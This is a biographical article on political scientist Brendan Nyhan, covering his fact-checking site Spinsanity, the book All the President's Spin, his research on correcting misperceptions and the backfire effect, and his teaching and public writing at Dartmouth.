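# Brendan Nyhan's career from Spinsanity to Dartmouth

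## Swarthmore, Spinsanity and All the President's Spin, 1996 to 2005

Brendan Nyhan is an American political scientist at Dartmouth College who studies why people hold false beliefs about politics and health, and whether accurate information changes their minds. He first worked on the subject as a fact-checker. In 2001 he helped found Spinsanity, one of the first websites to check political claims, and much of his later research tests assumptions that he and his co-editors made there.

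Spin means presenting facts selectively or ambiguously so that the audience draws a conclusion the facts do not support, even if every word is true. Fact-checking means publicly testing a politician's or commentator's claim against the evidence. Graves (2013), in *Deciding What's True*, a dissertation on the journalists who do this work, distinguishes it from the older magazine practice of checking an article before it goes to print, which aims to remove errors rather than publicise them. A misperception is a factual belief that is false or unsupported by the best available evidence. Showing that a speaker's spin caused a listener's misperception requires evidence.

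Nyhan's Dartmouth CV lists a BA in political science with high honors from Swarthmore College, in Pennsylvania, in 2000. At Swarthmore, he and another student, Ben Fritz, started a progressive student journal. In 2000, before he began analyzing campaign messages, he also helped to produce them as deputy communications director for Ed Bernstein, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Nevada. From 2001 to 2003 he worked at Benetech, a technology nonprofit in Silicon Valley. Fritz, Keefer and Nyhan (2004), in *About the authors*, describe the Benetech job as managing new projects and later marketing and fundraising.

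Fact-checking existed before 2001, but there was little of it, especially online. Dobbs (2011), in *The Rise of Political Fact-checking*, begins the modern history of fact-checking with Ronald Reagan. The *Washington Post* ran sidebars checking Reagan's statements after eight of his 46 presidential news conferences, four of them in 1982. In the 1992 campaign, CNN and the Associated Press tried "ad watches", reports on the accuracy of campaign commercials, and by 2000 the Associated Press was checking nearly all the primary and presidential debates. Fact-checking was less common outside campaigns. Graves and Glaisyer (2012), in *The Fact-Checking Universe in Spring 2012*, searched a news database and found no outlet that ran a "fact check" after the State of the Union address in 2000 or 2001. They also found that the number of fact-checking pieces more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, although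 their search caught only stories containing "fact-check", "truth squad", "ad watch" or a variant of these.

The organisations that now dominate the field came later: FactCheck.org in 2003, and PolitiFact and the *Post*'s Fact Checker column in 2007. Graves suggests that fact-checking in its present form can fairly be dated to 9 December 2001, when the blogger Ken Layne told the mainstream press that "we can Fact Check your ass". Spinsanity had started about nine months earlier.

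### How Spinsanity worked

The site had three editors: Nyhan, Fritz and Bryan Keefer, a Stanford graduate. They ran it alongside their day jobs. Their farewell post dates the start to March 2001, but *Meet Spinsanity*, the online magazine Salon's February 2002 announcement that it was taking them on as columnists, gives April. Salon also quoted their mission statement, in which they complained that, for all the grumbling about spin, "no one is adequately documenting the full ramifications". Their motto was "Countering rhetoric with reason". In 2003 Nyhan received an award of distinction from the Paul Mongerson Prize, a competition for investigative reporting about news coverage. In 2004 the editors moved to a weekly column on the commentary page of the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. They published more than 400 articles in just under four years.

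Spinsanity's editors criticised both sides, and sometimes defended politicians who had been quoted out of context. In September 2002, Nyhan showed that part of a dispute over politicising the war on terrorism rested on a remark by President George W. Bush taken out of context (The Fallacy Files, *Spinning Out of Context*, 2002). Bush had said the Senate was "not interested in the security of the American people", but he was talking about civil service rules in the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. The editors also criticised *Slate*. Nyhan (2005) recalled that its "Bushisms" and "Kerryisms" columns had both twisted the men's words to fit an existing narrative.

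They spent years trying to correct one false story. In May 2001 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, announced $43 million in aid for Afghanistan. According to The Providence Phoenix, most news reports correctly described this as humanitarian aid for Afghans, not money for the Taliban government. Then on 22 May the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Robert Scheer wrote of a "gift of $43 million to the Taliban rulers of Afghanistan", and other commentators made the same mistake. Nyhan objected on the site in September 2001. In February 2003, in a post later reprinted by the blog Rants n Reviews (2008), he wrote that the story "refuses to die" after "myriad attempts to correct the record". By then the film-maker Michael Moore had put a version of it into his documentary *Bowling for Columbine*, giving the sum as $245 million over two years. Fritz (2002), in *Viewer beware*, pointed out that this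 money had paid for food programmes run by the United Nations and private aid groups.

Fritz's article had better luck with another error. Moore had shown a 1988 Bush campaign advertisement with the caption "Willie Horton released. Then kills again." The original advertisement did not mention Horton, and Horton had not killed anyone while on furlough from prison; he had raped a woman. In September 2003 Nyhan reported that Moore had altered the DVD in response to criticism. A single author with a disc to reissue could evidently be embarrassed into a change, whereas the Taliban story had no single owner. (Fritz had a slip of his own to fix. He had written of 68 homicides in the United Kingdom where he meant gun homicides, and a clarification went up the next morning.)

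### An article in detail: "Fahrenheit 9/11"

Nyhan's (2004) long piece on Moore's next film, *Fahrenheit 9/11*, shows the site's method most clearly. The film condemned Bush's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nyhan conceded at the outset that it seemed free of the "silly and obvious errors" of Moore's earlier work, but he objected to what it led viewers to infer.

For example, Moore used a clip about the 2000 election in Florida in which the CNN analyst Jeffrey Toobin says that with a statewide recount Al Gore won "under every scenario". Nyhan countered with the findings of a consortium of news organisations that had examined the ballots. Bush would have won the recount ordered by the Florida Supreme Court, had it gone ahead, whether officials counted only undervotes (ballots on which the machine had read no choice for president) or also counted overvotes (ballots with more than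 one choice marked) in just the counties that reportedly meant to include them. Toobin's statement assumed that every county would consider overvotes. Nyhan acknowledged signs that the supervising judge might have told them to.

In his narration about the Saudi flights, Moore describes the grounding of all air traffic "in the days following September 11", then says the White House approved planes for the bin Laden family and other Saudis, who left "after September 13th". The date is correct, but Moore did not tell viewers that flights out of the country resumed on the 14th, leaving them to suppose that the bin Ladens flew while everyone else was stuck.

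The largest number in the film is $1.4 billion, the sum Moore said Saudi royals and their associates had given "the Bush family, their friends and their related businesses" over three decades. Nyhan took his rebuttal from the *Newsweek* reporters Michael Isikoff and Mark Hosenball. Nearly 90% of the total was Saudi government contracts with BDM, a defence contractor owned by the Carlyle Group, an investment firm. The elder George Bush had no official role at Carlyle when BDM won the contracts and received the money, though he had given one paid speech and made one trip for the firm. He joined its Asian advisory board only after Carlyle had sold BDM. The younger Bush had sat on the board of a different Carlyle company and left before the first Saudi contract. This rebuts most of the figure, but Nyhan did not address the remaining sum of a little over $140 million.

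Elsewhere he corrected Moore's order of events. Moore suggested that the bin Ladens profited when Carlyle took the weapons maker United Defense public and withdrew their investment afterwards, but Matt Labash of *The Weekly Standard* had found that they withdrew before the first filing. Moore also hinted that the United States had invaded Afghanistan for a gas pipeline planned by the oil company Unocal, but Unocal had dropped the project in 1998.

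Little of this was original reporting. Nyhan gathered what other journalists and the 9/11 Commission had already established, compared it with the narration, and asked whether the implied conclusion followed. The method's strength was that readers could check every step, but its accuracy depended on the reporters he relied on. The tone of the subtitle, "The temperature at which Michael Moore's pants burn", does not clearly fit the aim of countering rhetoric with reason.

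When the conservative activist David Horowitz cited the column, Nyhan (2006) wrote in *David Horowitz cites Spinsanity on "Fahrenheit 9/11"* that he was surprised and a little embarrassed, since the site had criticised Horowitz too. Critics on both the left and the right attacked the editors themselves. In *Spinsanity's Inanity*, Rampton accused them of a "deceptive attack" on the left-leaning media monitor FAIR, after Fritz defended newspapers that FAIR had faulted for applauding the attempted coup in Venezuela in 2002. From the right, The Washington Times (2004) called Keefer's article on campaign spin for the *Columbia Journalism Review* a "poorly disguised hit-piece on the Bush White House". Complaints from both sides do not establish that a fact-checker is fair, since both may be justified.

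### The argument of the book

Nyhan had remarked in the Moore article that Bush also used half-truth and insinuation. A month later, on 3 August 2004, he, Fritz and Keefer published *All the President's Spin: George W. Bush, the Media and the Truth*, which made that case at length. On the book's web page, they charged Bush with using "half-truths and strategically ambiguous language" to sell his policies, from tax cuts to the war in Iraq (Fritz, Keefer and Nyhan 2004). They did not address whether the policies were good. In *Soundbite*, an interview with Sanchez for the magazine *Reason*, they accused Bush of mastering the misleading but technically true statement, not simply of lying.

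The tax chapter has the neatest example, which Matthew Yglesias of *The American Prospect* explained in a review that Nyhan and his co-authors posted. Bush had said of his plan that "the highest-percentage tax cuts go to the lowest-income Americans". Suppose a poor taxpayer's income tax falls from $100 to $50, a cut of 50%, and a rich taxpayer's falls from $100,000 to $75,000, a cut of 25%. By Bush's measure the poor taxpayer has done twice as well, but the rich taxpayer has saved $25,000, five hundred times as much as the poor taxpayer's $50. Each percentage is a share of what that person paid before, so a tiny saving on a tiny bill can be a large percentage. Nothing in Bush's sentence is false, but a listener who takes it to mean that most of the benefit goes to the poor has it backwards.

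Other items on Yglesias's list are also technically true but misleading. Bush promised that a waitress with two children and an income of $22,000 would pay no income tax under his plan, but she already paid none. His statement that the plan would take 25% of the budget surplus, however, was false, because the real figure was 35%. The book's evidence is thus broader than its thesis about technical truth, and in places more damaging to Bush.

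The stem-cell example depends on the word "exist". Bush announced that "more than 60 genetically diverse stem-cell lines already exist". Fritz told Sanchez that most people took this to mean 60 lines that scientists could use. Only 19 were ready for research when the book went to press, and fewer had been ready at the time of the announcement. On Iraq, Keefer complained that the administration had removed the caveats from its intelligence and presented what remained as certain.

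*All the President's Spin* argued that reporters let such statements pass because of the way they work. A journalist on deadline has no time to take apart a complicated claim, and if he calls it misleading in his own voice, colleagues and readers may think him biased. It is safer to quote someone from the other party, but then the public sees two politicians disagreeing and doesn't learn which of them is right. A technically true statement is even safer for the speaker, because it contains no plain falsehood for the reporter to point out.

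Journalists who had worked through the period disagreed about this explanation. Dobbs, who was on the *Post*'s national security team before the Iraq war, largely agreed with the book. He thought that the conventions of "he said, she said" reporting discouraged reporters from using their own judgment, and that leading Democrats were not supplying the other side. Robert Kaiser, a former managing editor of the paper, told him that conventions had nothing to do with it. The country was traumatised after 11 September, Kaiser said, and "we simply didn't do our job". Both men had in mind the Knight-Ridder newspapers, whose Washington bureau did publish sceptical stories. Nyhan had praised the same bureau to Sanchez for working from public records because it lacked high-level sources. The example weakens a strong version of the book's argument, because Knight-Ridder's reporters worked under broadly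 the same norms and were not taken in.

### Reception, and whether the book was nonpartisan

The book sold well for a few weeks. *Press coverage*, a log kept by Fritz, Keefer and Nyhan (2005), shows the book entering the *New York Times* paperback nonfiction list at number 17, peaking at number 14 on the list dated 5 September 2004, and then slipping to 19 and 29. On 12 August Keefer had appeared on *The Daily Show*, where the host, Jon Stewart, told viewers to get the book and called it "non-ideological". The log also lists a critical review on 25 September in the conservative *Weekly Standard*. Nyhan had drawn on the magazine's reporting about Moore that summer.

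Not all the doubters were conservatives. In The Forward's *You Spin Me Right 'Round*, Ari Melber, a former Senate aide, found the remedies vague: journalists should rethink objectivity, more people might get their news from comedy programmes, and bloggers should check facts. His more serious objection was that Nyhan and his co-authors had not proved that Bush's methods damaged the political system. Voters were divided about Bush, he argued, and neither camp seemed swayed by the other's spin. This objection was fair. Nyhan and his co-authors had documented what Bush said and how the press reported it, but to show harm they would have needed evidence of what the public came to believe as a result, which close reading of speeches cannot provide.

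The most common doubt was whether a book about one president, published three months before he stood for re-election, could be nonpartisan. The student reviewer in The GW Hatchet's *Authors strip down Bush spin* thought the claim "a little far-fetched". The tax chapter drew its statistics largely from liberal research groups, and the authors could not challenge Bush's "average" tax cut figure without seeming to question the cut itself. The same reviewer admired the Iraq chapters, which stuck to the administration's own words and traced the shift from "weapons of mass destruction" to "weapons programs". Publishers Weekly's *All the President's Spin* said that the authors dealt "evenhandedly" with Bill Clinton, Reagan and John Kerry, Bush's Democratic opponent. Yglesias warmly recommended the book to liberals and assured them that it was "purely anti-Bush stuff".

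Nyhan answered the question in an interview with Elliston, saying that the book was "a case study of a much larger problem" and that the other side was "far from innocent". He said the next president would have the same incentives to do what Bush had done. The authors' treatment of Kerry gave some support to this. Kerry liked to say that the country had lost 3 million jobs, but Keefer told Sanchez that this was true only of the private sector and that the total loss was 1.1 or 1.2 million. Keefer told *Congressional Quarterly* that "pointing out the truth isn't the same as taking sides", a remark that Stanford Magazine's *Know Spin Zone* (2004) repeated.

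This seems right as a defence of the method, since an author who would apply the same test to anyone is not partisan merely because he has applied it to one man. It is a weaker defence of the book's comparative claim that Bush had "set a new standard" in the sophistication and consistency of his spin. The reviewer in *Books in Canada* called that claim "a tough case to prove". A case study of one administration cannot rank it against others, and Nyhan himself had told Sanchez that "there's no universal metric of dishonesty". The issue of balance persisted, and in 2006 it led to a dispute between Nyhan and *The American Prospect*.

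By the autumn of 2004 the editors had come to doubt how much they could do from a commentary page. In an *Inquirer* column on 11 November, after Bush's re-election, they wrote that politicians would change their behaviour only when front pages and lead television stories consistently pointed out their dishonesty. They closed the site on 19 January 2005. In *Goodbye from Spinsanity* (Fritz, Keefer and Nyhan, 2005), they gave fatigue as the reason, writing that the work had taken "vast amounts" of their time and had been "rewarding but exhausting". They added that the mainstream press and sites such as FactCheck.org now gave fact-checking sustained attention, which they had not done in 2001, though the editors thought more was needed. Keefer already worked at one of those sites, the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s CJR Daily. Fritz was a reporter at *Variety*, and Nyhan was studying for a doctorate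 at Duke University.

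## Duke, Michigan and research on correcting false beliefs, 2003 to 2011

Nyhan started graduate school at Duke on a fellowship in 2003 and kept editing Spinsanity for more than a year, until it closed. He received his MA in political science in 2005 and his PhD in 2009, according to his CV. His adviser was John Aldrich, a scholar of American political parties. In an interview with his old department, Nyhan said that he became interested in researching scandal and misinformation at Duke, and that he met his two most frequent co-authors, Jason Reifler and Jacob Montgomery, there.

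Nyhan's dissertation was probably about political scandal. He said it was not about misinformation in *Q&A with James O. Freedman Presidential government professor Brendan Nyhan*, published in the student newspaper The Dartmouth. In March 2009, the year he received his doctorate, he gave a talk on the network of scandal allegations in Congress, and in his later article on presidential scandal he thanks Aldrich and the four other scholars he names as his mentors at Duke. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Truth Is Out There*, this line of work began when a professor remarked that "scandals are found" and Nyhan wondered how anyone knew that they weren't simply made.

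In May 2011, Nyhan posted a draft paper on presidential scandals on his blog (Nyhan 2011, *New paper on presidential scandal*). The published version, *Scandal Potential* (Nyhan 2014), defined a media scandal as a controversy that the mainstream press widely recognises as a scandal, whether or not anyone has proved wrongdoing. Nyhan argued that the press and the opposition party produce such scandals together, because reporters are reluctant to pursue an allegation that no opposition politician will repeat, and the opposition cannot spread one without coverage. He therefore expected scandals to be more likely when the opposition party's supporters strongly dislike the president, and so want to hear allegations, and also when other news is scarce.

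Nyhan tested both predictions on the *Washington Post*'s coverage from 1977 to 2008. The second was harder to test because scandals also push other stories off the front page, so a correlation between scandals and other news wouldn't show which caused the other. He therefore used disasters and tragedies, which fill the news for reasons unrelated to the president's conduct. Scandals were less likely and less intense when such events filled the news, and more likely when opposition supporters disapproved of the president. Nyhan conceded that some evidence is strong enough to cause a scandal in any conditions, and his theory mainly concerns the many allegations that are ambiguous. The theory also makes testable a complaint from *All the President's Spin* that reporters wait for the other party to supply their criticism.

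The theory gained some support in 2013, when Barack Obama faced three controversies at once, over the tax authorities' treatment of conservative groups, the fatal attack on the American mission in Benghazi, and the seizure of Associated Press records. Dartmouth College's *Government Professor Stays Ahead of the Scandal Curve* (2013) reported that, according to Nyhan's paper, Obama's risk of scandal had been rising steeply. A single case is weak evidence for a statistical theory, but Nyhan had set out the argument two years earlier, when Obama's record was still largely free of scandal.

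While at Duke, he also blogged briefly in 2006 for *The American Prospect*, the liberal magazine that had warmly reviewed his book. He wrote media criticism and left after several posts criticising liberal commentators. By his account, the online editor, Sam Rosenfeld, asked him to concentrate on conservative targets, and he refused. Rosenfeld denied this. The magazine's editor, Michael Tomasky, said that it was willing to criticise liberals, but that several of Nyhan's posts had been "either inaccurate or an effort to draw equivalencies where none existed". He also accused Nyhan of self-promotion. A writer who criticises each party in turn can easily give the impression that both are at fault equally often, although applying the same test to both, as Spinsanity did, does not imply this.

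### "When Corrections Fail"

Spinsanity's editors had assumed that people who saw the evidence would reconsider their beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler began testing this in the autumn of 2005 with survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then compare their answers. Their 2008 draft of *When Corrections Fail* reported four experiments, and the journal *Political Behavior* published the paper in 2010.

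In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler expected motivated reasoning, the habit of judging information by whether it suits the side or conclusion one prefers, to make corrections less effective. Someone who reads an unwelcome fact looks for arguments against it, and usually finds some. Nyhan and Reifler therefore predicted that a correction would fail to persuade the people most attached to the misperception. They also made a stronger prediction, that a correction would sometimes strengthen these people's belief, because arguing against it would leave them with more reasons for their view than before. They called this a backfire effect.

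The participants were undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest, who took part online for course credit. In the first experiment, 130 students read a mock Associated Press report of a campaign stop by President Bush in October 2004. It quoted a real speech in which Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein "would pass weapons or materials or information to terrorist networks". Some students, chosen at random, read a version that went on to describe the Duelfer Report, the official American investigation which found that, just before the invasion, Iraq had neither stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction nor an active programme to make them. The others read the article without that passage. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them right before American forces arrived.

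Nyhan and Reifler analysed the answers with a regression equation:

Y = β0 + β1 × Correction + β2 × Ideology + β3 × (Correction × Ideology) + β4 × Knowledge

Y is belief in the misperception. Correction is 1 for students who read the extra passage and 0 for the rest, Ideology runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative), and Knowledge is a score on five factual questions about politics. The effect of the correction on a given student is β1 + β3 × Ideology, so it can vary with ideology. The correction worked on a group if this effect is below zero, failed if it is indistinguishable from zero, and backfired if it is above zero.

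The correction made no significant difference across all the students, but it had opposite effects on different political groups. It made very liberal students less likely to believe in the weapons and had no clear effect on those between liberal and centrist. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected article agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

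Nyhan and Reifler pointed out that distrust of the media does not easily explain the conservatives' answers, since readers who distrust a news report should ignore it and keep the same opinion. But the two groups together had only 33 conservatives, and the percentages imply that at most nine of those who read the correction agreed with the statement. The wording may also have affected the answers, because a student who had just learned that inspectors found nothing could take "hide or destroy" as an explanation of why, and so agree partly because of the correction.

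In the spring of 2006 Nyhan and Reifler ran a second round with 197 students. They repeated the Iraq experiment with a shorter article and a simpler question, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had had the weapons. They suggested that the different result might reflect the Bush administration's move away from the weapons as its justification for the war, conservatives' declining concern about Iraq, or the new wording. They had also attributed the articles to either the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com, expecting conservatives to resist the *Times* more strongly, but the source made no detectable difference.

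The other topics came from the Spinsanity years. One article quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue, and the correction explained that revenue had fallen for three years after the first cut. This correction also backfired among conservatives. Without the correction, 36% of them agreed with the claim, compared with 67% who read it. Other students' views hardly changed. Another article concerned a misperception more likely to appeal to liberals, that Bush had banned stem-cell research, when he had only restricted federal funding for it. The correction worked on centrists and conservatives but not on liberals, though it did not strengthen their belief. A further experiment, which Nyhan and Reifler mention only in a footnote, corrected the Afghan pipeline claim from *Fahrenheit 9/11* and produced no significant results.

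| Experiment | Group expected to resist | Result in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons, autumn 2005 | Conservatives | Backfire |
| Iraqi weapons, spring 2006 | Conservatives | Correction worked |
| Tax cuts and revenue, spring 2006 | Conservatives | Backfire |
| Stem-cell "ban", spring 2006 | Liberals | No significant change |
| Afghan pipeline, spring 2006 | Liberals | No significant change |

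The paper found a backfire in two of five experiments, which covered four topics, though The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) describes this as two of five topics. One of the two backfires did not recur when the researchers tried the experiment again a few months later. The evidence for resistance was broader than the evidence for backfire, and the paper's title refers only to resistance.

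### Michigan and the vaccine trial

From 2009 to 2011 Nyhan was a Robert Wood Johnson Scholar in Health Policy Research at the University of Michigan's School of Public Health. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, set up the programme to bring economists, political scientists and sociologists into health policy, and paid people with recent doctorates to study it for two years. Nyhan used his time there to study misinformation in health care, according to Swarthmore College's *Monitoring Misinformation*.

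He arrived during the fight over Obama's health care bill, which gave him an obvious first case. Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008, had falsely claimed that the bill would create "death panels" of officials to decide which patients deserved care. Nyhan published an article on the persistence of the myth in 2010, and later tested a correction of it with Reifler and Peter Ubel, a physician. They reported in the journal *Medical Care* in 2013 that the correction reduced belief in the myth among people who disliked Palin and among her admirers who knew little about politics, but backfired among her politically knowledgeable admirers. Motivated reasoning would predict this result, since the people who know most about politics have the most counterarguments to draw on.

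In 2011 the Michigan programme gave Nyhan, Reifler, Sean Richey and the paediatrician Gary Freed $23,000 to study how parents respond to information about the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Many parents feared that it caused autism, which it does not. The resulting trial, published in *Pediatrics* in 2014 as *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, was much larger than the student experiments: a nationally representative online survey of 1,759 parents with children under 18 at home. Nyhan and his colleagues randomly assigned the parents to a control group or to one of four messages, which they took largely from public health material already in use:

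- an explanation that there is no evidence linking the vaccine to autism;
- a written description of the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella;
- photographs of children with these diseases;
- a mother's account of an infant who nearly died of measles.

None of the four made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. Parents who read the first were less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, but among those with the least favourable view of vaccines it also reduced the stated intention to vaccinate. The photographs increased belief in a link with autism, and the story of the infant increased belief in serious side effects.

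In this trial, the false belief declined, but so did the intention to vaccinate. Journalists often described this as another case of backfire, though a backfire effect is an increase in the false belief itself. Perhaps parents who gave up the autism argument thought of other reasons for a decision they had already made. Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern in a study of the flu vaccine published in 2015. Correcting the myth that the vaccine causes flu reduced belief in it, but people who were very worried about side effects became less willing to be vaccinated. Both studies measured people's stated intentions, not whether they got vaccinated. Even so, the results were a serious warning to health agencies, many of which had assumed that correcting the false belief would be enough.

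Nyhan thought a consensus was possible, at least on vaccines, because they are "not inherently linked to ideology", as he said in remarks quoted in Swarthmore College's *Political Scientist Brendan Nyhan '00 Tackles False Beliefs in Latest Study*. The pandemic later made that much harder to believe about the United States.

### What became of the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* became the most cited article published in *Political Behavior* between 2010 and 2015. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) explains why the finding caused alarm. Psychologists already knew that false beliefs are hard to shift, but if corrections backfire, correcting fake news can be "worse than useless". In *Misinformation and Fact-checking* (2012), Nyhan and Reifler warned journalists against repeating a false claim or phrasing a correction as a negation. They recommended using graphics and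 sources whom the audience trusts, such as members of its own party. They did not advise journalists to stop fact-checking, and suggested that it might discourage politicians from making misleading claims.

Other researchers then had trouble finding the effect. Haglin (2017) repeated the flu vaccine study in *The limitations of the backfire effect* and did not reproduce the adverse result. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published the largest test, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, in 2019. In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, they corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing polarised subjects on which a backfire seemed most likely. They concluded that no correction had reliably produced one. Participants generally moved towards the facts, including facts that embarrassed their own side. With samples of this size, Wood and Porter would have been very unlikely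 to miss an effect as large as the one among Nyhan and Reifler's 33 conservatives. Their result cannot exclude a backfire in some small group or unusual setting, but it rules out the popular idea that corrections generally backfire.

Nyhan responded by working with them. During the 2016 campaign he, Reifler, Porter and Wood tested a correction of Donald Trump's convention speech, in which Trump had suggested that crime was rising sharply. They told respondents that, according to official statistics, crime had fallen substantially over the long term. Nyhan said in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with government professor Brendan Nyhan* that this reduced the misperception even among Trump's supporters, whom he had expected to be the most resistant. He called the result encouraging and took it to mean that "all hope is not lost". The full article, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020),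 also reported that the correction had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump.

By 2021 Nyhan was arguing against the common reading of his own most famous paper. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Nyhan (2021) wrote that later research and media coverage had distorted how general the backfire effect was and exaggerated its importance. He now held that corrections are typically "at least somewhat effective", but that misperceptions last because the benefit of a correction fades or because politicians and the media counteract it by repeating the false claim. In the abstract of *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, reproduced by a Harvard repository, Nyhan (2021) said that the best approach was to stop false claims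 from becoming attached to group identities and to reduce the flow of cues from elites and the media that reinforce them.

Nyhan was right that others had exaggerated. In 2010 he and Reifler had written that people do not simply believe what they want to, and that enough clear evidence should change their minds. But he contributed to the exaggeration himself, giving a talk in 2015 entitled "Why 'Myth-Busting' (Usually) Doesn't Work". That "usually" is hard to reconcile with the 2021 article. He has changed his mind about how often corrections improve beliefs, and about whether backfire does much to explain why false beliefs persist. He still uses motivated reasoning to explain why people accept some facts more readily than others, and he still does not think that supplying accurate information is enough. His emphasis on politicians and the press recalls the Spinsanity editors' column of November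 2004.

His recent experiments test which corrections work and for how long. In 2025, he published a study in *Science Advances* with John Carey, Brian Fogarty, Marília Gehrke and Reifler on false claims of election fraud in the United States and Brazil. They tested "prebunking", which here meant giving people accurate information about how elections are kept secure before they saw the false claim. They also tested correction by credible sources, such as politicians whose side would have gained from the allegation, an idea close to the advice of 2012. Both methods increased confidence in elections. In another 2025 article, *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Nyhan and a partly different group of colleagues reported that correcting particular claims of fraud had no effect on people's broader beliefs about the integrity of elections.

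## Dartmouth, The Upshot and a year at Michigan, 2011 to 2019

Nyhan joined Dartmouth's Department of Government as an assistant professor in 2011, when his Michigan fellowship ended. He had accepted the job two years earlier and announced both positions in one blog post, *Nyhan world HQ on the move (twice)* (Nyhan, 2009). He later told The Dartmouth that the college appealed to him because he could teach able undergraduates in small classes and still work among serious researchers. Having gone to Swarthmore, he believed in liberal arts education. His CV on the department's site lists him as a full professor from 2016, with no associate professorship in between.

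He taught courses on the presidency, on quantitative analysis, and on political misinformation and conspiracy theories. He also taught Government 83, "Experiments in Politics", in which students and their professor carry out a study together and try to publish it.

### The seminar and the redacted documents

Each student in the seminar proposes an experiment on misperceptions or conspiracy theories. Nyhan limits the topics to his own subject so that he can advise the students properly. The class then runs one of the proposals, analyses the results and writes them up with him, which is possible because online survey experiments are cheap. Nyhan taught an earlier version at Duke in 2008 with $1,500 in grants, and Dartmouth's undergraduate research office gave $17,500 for five classes between 2011 and 2017.

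Dartmouth College's *Faculty, Undergraduates’ Paper on Voter Confidence Makes News* (2020) describes a later project in which undergraduates coded thousands of survey responses, worked on their own sections of the article and met Nyhan twice a week. One of them, Nicolas Berlinski, recalled Nyhan saying they would be co-authors if they fulfilled "the responsibilities of what it is to be a co-author".

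The 2014 class studied redactions, the black boxes that hide parts of the documents governments release. Officials often publish redacted documents to dispel a rumour. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) suspected that the redactions would undermine this effort, because readers may take them as a sign that the government has something to hide.

Their test case was TWA Flight 800, which exploded after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. According to a rival theory, the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and the government is covering it up. The class chose this theory because it is not partisan, and because people have heard of it but have less firm opinions about it than about, say, the Kennedy assassination.

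In the spring of 2014 they recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone first read a short article that gave balanced treatment to the official account and the missile theory. News reports commonly do this, and their paper cites *All the President's Spin*, which had criticized the habit, as evidence. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account, another read the same documents with black boxes added, and a control group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook. The boxes covered only blank space, so both document groups saw the same words, and any difference between them had to come from the boxes.

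All the participants then used a six-point scale to rate five statements about the crash, such as that a mechanical failure had caused it or that the government was hiding the truth. Nyhan and colleagues counted participants as conspiracy adherents if their average answer fell on the conspiracy side of the midpoint. Adherents made up 26% of the control group, 18% of those who read the clean documents and 24% of those who read the redacted ones. The difference between the two document groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the redacted group and the control group was not.

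The clean documents therefore worked as a correction, with no sign of a backfire effect, but the redactions cancelled most of the benefit. Inattention does not seem to explain this, since people spent about as long on the redacted documents (285 seconds on average) as on the clean ones (287 seconds). The class had also predicted that redactions would matter most to people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, but found no such difference. In a second experiment, they told readers that the government had redacted the documents to protect aviation safety and national security. Readers of the redacted version again believed in a conspiracy more than readers of the clean one, though this time both versions reduced belief compared with the control group.

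The title of Dartmouth College's *Dartmouth Study Finds Redacted Documents May Fuel Rather than Debunk Conspiracy Theory* (2016) overstates the result. Redacted documents did not leave people more suspicious than no documents in either experiment, so the results give officials no reason to withhold a document entirely rather than release it with redactions. The experiments do give officials a reason to redact less, although the participants were not a representative sample and the class did not test redaction boxes that hid real text.

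Later classes have focused more on fact-checking and social media. The 2016 class tested how people respond to a running tally of a politician's fact-check ratings, the 2017 class tested warnings and fact-check banners on false stories, and the 2018 class tested whether seeing news on social media makes it less credible. All three studies became journal articles.

### Writing for journalists and the public

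Nyhan also worked as a media critic for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, a magazine read by journalists, from 2011 to 2014. From 2014 to 2019 he contributed to The Upshot, the *New York Times* section on data and politics. Spinsanity's editors had come to doubt how much they could change from a commentary page, but in the *Review* he could at least address reporters directly.

He made the case for this work in a January 2017 interview with The Dartmouth. He said academics too often stay cloistered and then complain that public debate lacks sophistication. He thought they owed society a contribution in return for the support that makes their research possible, and that contributing also shows people the value of the research. He called political science "a complement to journalism, not a substitute". He welcomed data journalism but thought it needed theory and traditional reporting to make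 sense of the numbers.

Nyhan also thought public writing improved his research. He told Dartmouth Alumni Magazine that non-experts ask good questions because they challenge what experts take for granted. A news item might lead to a tweet and then to an Upshot column.

Some columns came directly from his experiments. In August 2016 he and his students wrote about the redaction study for the Monkey Cage, a political science blog at the *Washington Post*. Based on the difference between the redacted and clean documents, they argued that withholding information can create the perception of a cover-up "even when none exists".

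His Upshot columns before the 2016 election dealt more with how to read a campaign. In one, he asked whether Hillary Clinton was "likable" enough. In another, "Here's How to Avoid Getting Fooled on Election Night", he advised readers on which polls to take seriously. His best-remembered judgment from this period came in 2015, when he wrote that Donald Trump, who was then doing well in the polls for the Republican nomination, was "hardly" a "top-tier candidate".

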